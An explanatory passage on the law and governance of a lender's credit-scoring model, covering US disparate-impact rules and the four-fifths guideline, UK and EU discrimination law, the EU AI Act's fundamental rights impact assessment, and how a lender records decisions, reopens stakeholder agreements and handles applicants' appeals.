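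Other laws still apply in the meantime. Mortgage lenders can face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with their own strict rules. Mortgage lenders have sued over New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

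The 80% rule comes from the four-fifths guideline in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion. It never set the legal standard for loans. Even in employment it was a rule of thumb, so a test that passed could still be unlawful, and one that failed based on very few people could still be lawful. On 8 December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 to rescind the guideline, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still face disparate-impact claims, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) pointed out before the vote. The EEOC also said its plan wouldn't affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines, National Law Review reports.

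The US Justice Department goes further in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), arguing that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if an employer makes it to alter the racial balance. It relies partly on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven in 2009 for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. On the department's reading, an employer could be at risk for training a model to meet a racial gap limit, even if the model never used race. The opinion concerns employment and doesn't bind courts, and former agency leaders have called it a risk to employers (Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026)).

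A safer option is to collect new information from everyone. If rent records help the lender identify good borrowers of every race and sex, the lender has a business reason to use them regardless of their effect on the gap.

### What British and European law allows

British and EU law make a similar distinction, but neither sets a fixed ratio like four-fifths. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, treating someone less favourably because of race or sex is direct discrimination, and a good motive is generally no defence. An older man refused at 590 could cite the young woman approved at 585. The Act permits some "positive action" to overcome a group's disadvantage, but it must be proportionate, and a lender would be taking a risk by assuming that separate cut-offs qualify.

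A lender's neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the lender can show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Predicting repayment is a legitimate aim, but the lender may struggle to show that its model is proportionate if its own developers found an equally accurate one with a smaller gap between groups.

EU directives apply the same two ideas to race and sex in the supply of services, including loans. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when the difference reflected real risks. The directives on age, religion and disability cover employment but not lending, so protection for those groups in lending depends on national law.

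### The European duty to assess effects on rights

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain other users (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*), including lenders that score people's creditworthiness. The lender in the example would therefore have to comply if it operated in the EU.

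The assessment must describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, who it is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. The organisation then sends a completed template to a national authority. *Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high risk AI systems* allows it to reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment. The EU's AI Office is still developing the template, according to Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the key elements of a model template.

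Article 27 doesn't require organisations to consult the people affected, so a lender could complete the new assessment without speaking to any applicants. An explanatory recital says only that organisations could involve representatives of those affected, independent experts and civil society groups "where appropriate". The European Parliament's 2023 draft was stronger and would have given outside bodies six weeks to respond. The EU's data protection law, which already applies, tells organisations to seek people's views on risky uses of their data, but only where appropriate.

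Amendments adopted in June 2026 postponed the duty until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Aona AI explains.

### A record of the decision

A written record lets people who weren't at the meeting see what the group decided and why, for example if the lender's group accepts the model with the five-point gap.

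| Entry | What the lender writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | Use the model that earns £277,000, for one year. If reversed refusals push the gap above five points, the reversals stand and the group meets again |
| Options considered | The £286,000 model with an eight-point gap, and keeping the loan officers, with the same measurements for each |
| Reasons | Applicants' representatives thought eight points too large, and the finance director accepted the lower profit as a trial |
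| Objections | One representative opposes any refusal by a computer. The finance director expects the lost profit to grow |
| Measurements | Approval rates by subgroup, with margins of error; defaults; complaints and how many succeed |
| Reopening | The events that trigger a new round, who can call one, and which system the lender uses meanwhile |

Amsterdam's entry for its welfare model in the public Algorithm Register shows how much a record can leave out. It describes the model's purpose and data, the impact assessments, and the staff who check each case. It marks the model "Out of use" but lists no numerical limits or objections and doesn't explain why the model's use ended. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, two years after the model's end date, but left in the claim that the model is better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. The pilot had contradicted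 that claim.

A full record carries a legal risk. Under the US test for disparate impact in employment, the plaintiff must first show that a practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. A list of rejected models could supply that evidence, but it could also help the employer by showing what each alternative would have cost. The Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to interpret "equally effective" strictly, which would make a cheaper model easier to defend.

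Curto and Comim would count participation as effective only if the model meets its published fairness objectives and participants rate the process positively, a stricter standard than most consultations face.

### What reopens the agreement

Autili and colleagues recommend that designers specify how a system will learn about changes in people's preferences and detect conflicts, rather than try to settle every preference in advance. A lender can do this by listing events that require a response.

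| Event | First response |
|---|---|
| The gap is above five points even after allowing for the margin of error | The group meets within 30 days |
| After a year, it is still too early to tell | The group decides whether to keep the limit or find another check |
| New applicants differ noticeably from those in the training data | Developers repeat the tests |
| More than a tenth of complaints succeed | Staff look for a common cause |
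| The law changes, or developers retrain the model | The lender checks every term of the agreement again |

The CFPB suggests two checks for credit scores that also suit this purpose: comparing default rates across score bands, and comparing recent applicants with those the lender used to validate the system. It doesn't say how often to run them. More frequent checks can produce more false alarms. If a fair model has a 5% chance of failing each monthly test by chance, and the tests are independent, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one in a year. The lender could repeat a failed test on new data before calling the stakeholders back.

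The agreement should also say which system the lender will use during renegotiation, since whoever benefits from that system has a reason to delay. For example, the lender could send refusals in the affected subgroup to a loan officer until the stakeholders reach a new agreement.

### Appeals by people who took no part

Most people assessed using a model will never have heard of the agreement. The market trader might complain that her file contains a mistake, that the lender misapplied its rule, or that the rule itself is unfair. A loan officer can deal with the first two complaints. The third needs to reach people who can change the rule, so the lender should put it to the group at its next review and tell her the result. Applicants' representatives approved the rule, but that doesn't answer her objection, because she didn't choose them.

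If a lender in the EU or the UK makes a significant decision about someone by computer alone, that person generally has the right to give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. American lenders have to give reasons for a refusal, but federal credit law gives applicants no general right to have a person reconsider it.

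Appeals can also bring back the inequality that the first part of the rule was meant to limit. Suppose two subgroups have 200 applicants each, and the lender wrongly refuses 30 people in each. If 40% of those refused in one subgroup complain, but only 10% in the other, the lender corrects 12 mistakes in the first and three in the second. These corrections alone add 4.5 percentage points to the gap, almost the whole allowance. When a complaint reveals a mistake that could affect others, the lender should therefore recheck every similar refusal, including those nobody challenged.

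People who never apply because they expect a refusal have no decision to appeal. The lender could let debt advisers and community groups challenge the rule on their behalf without first finding a refused applicant.
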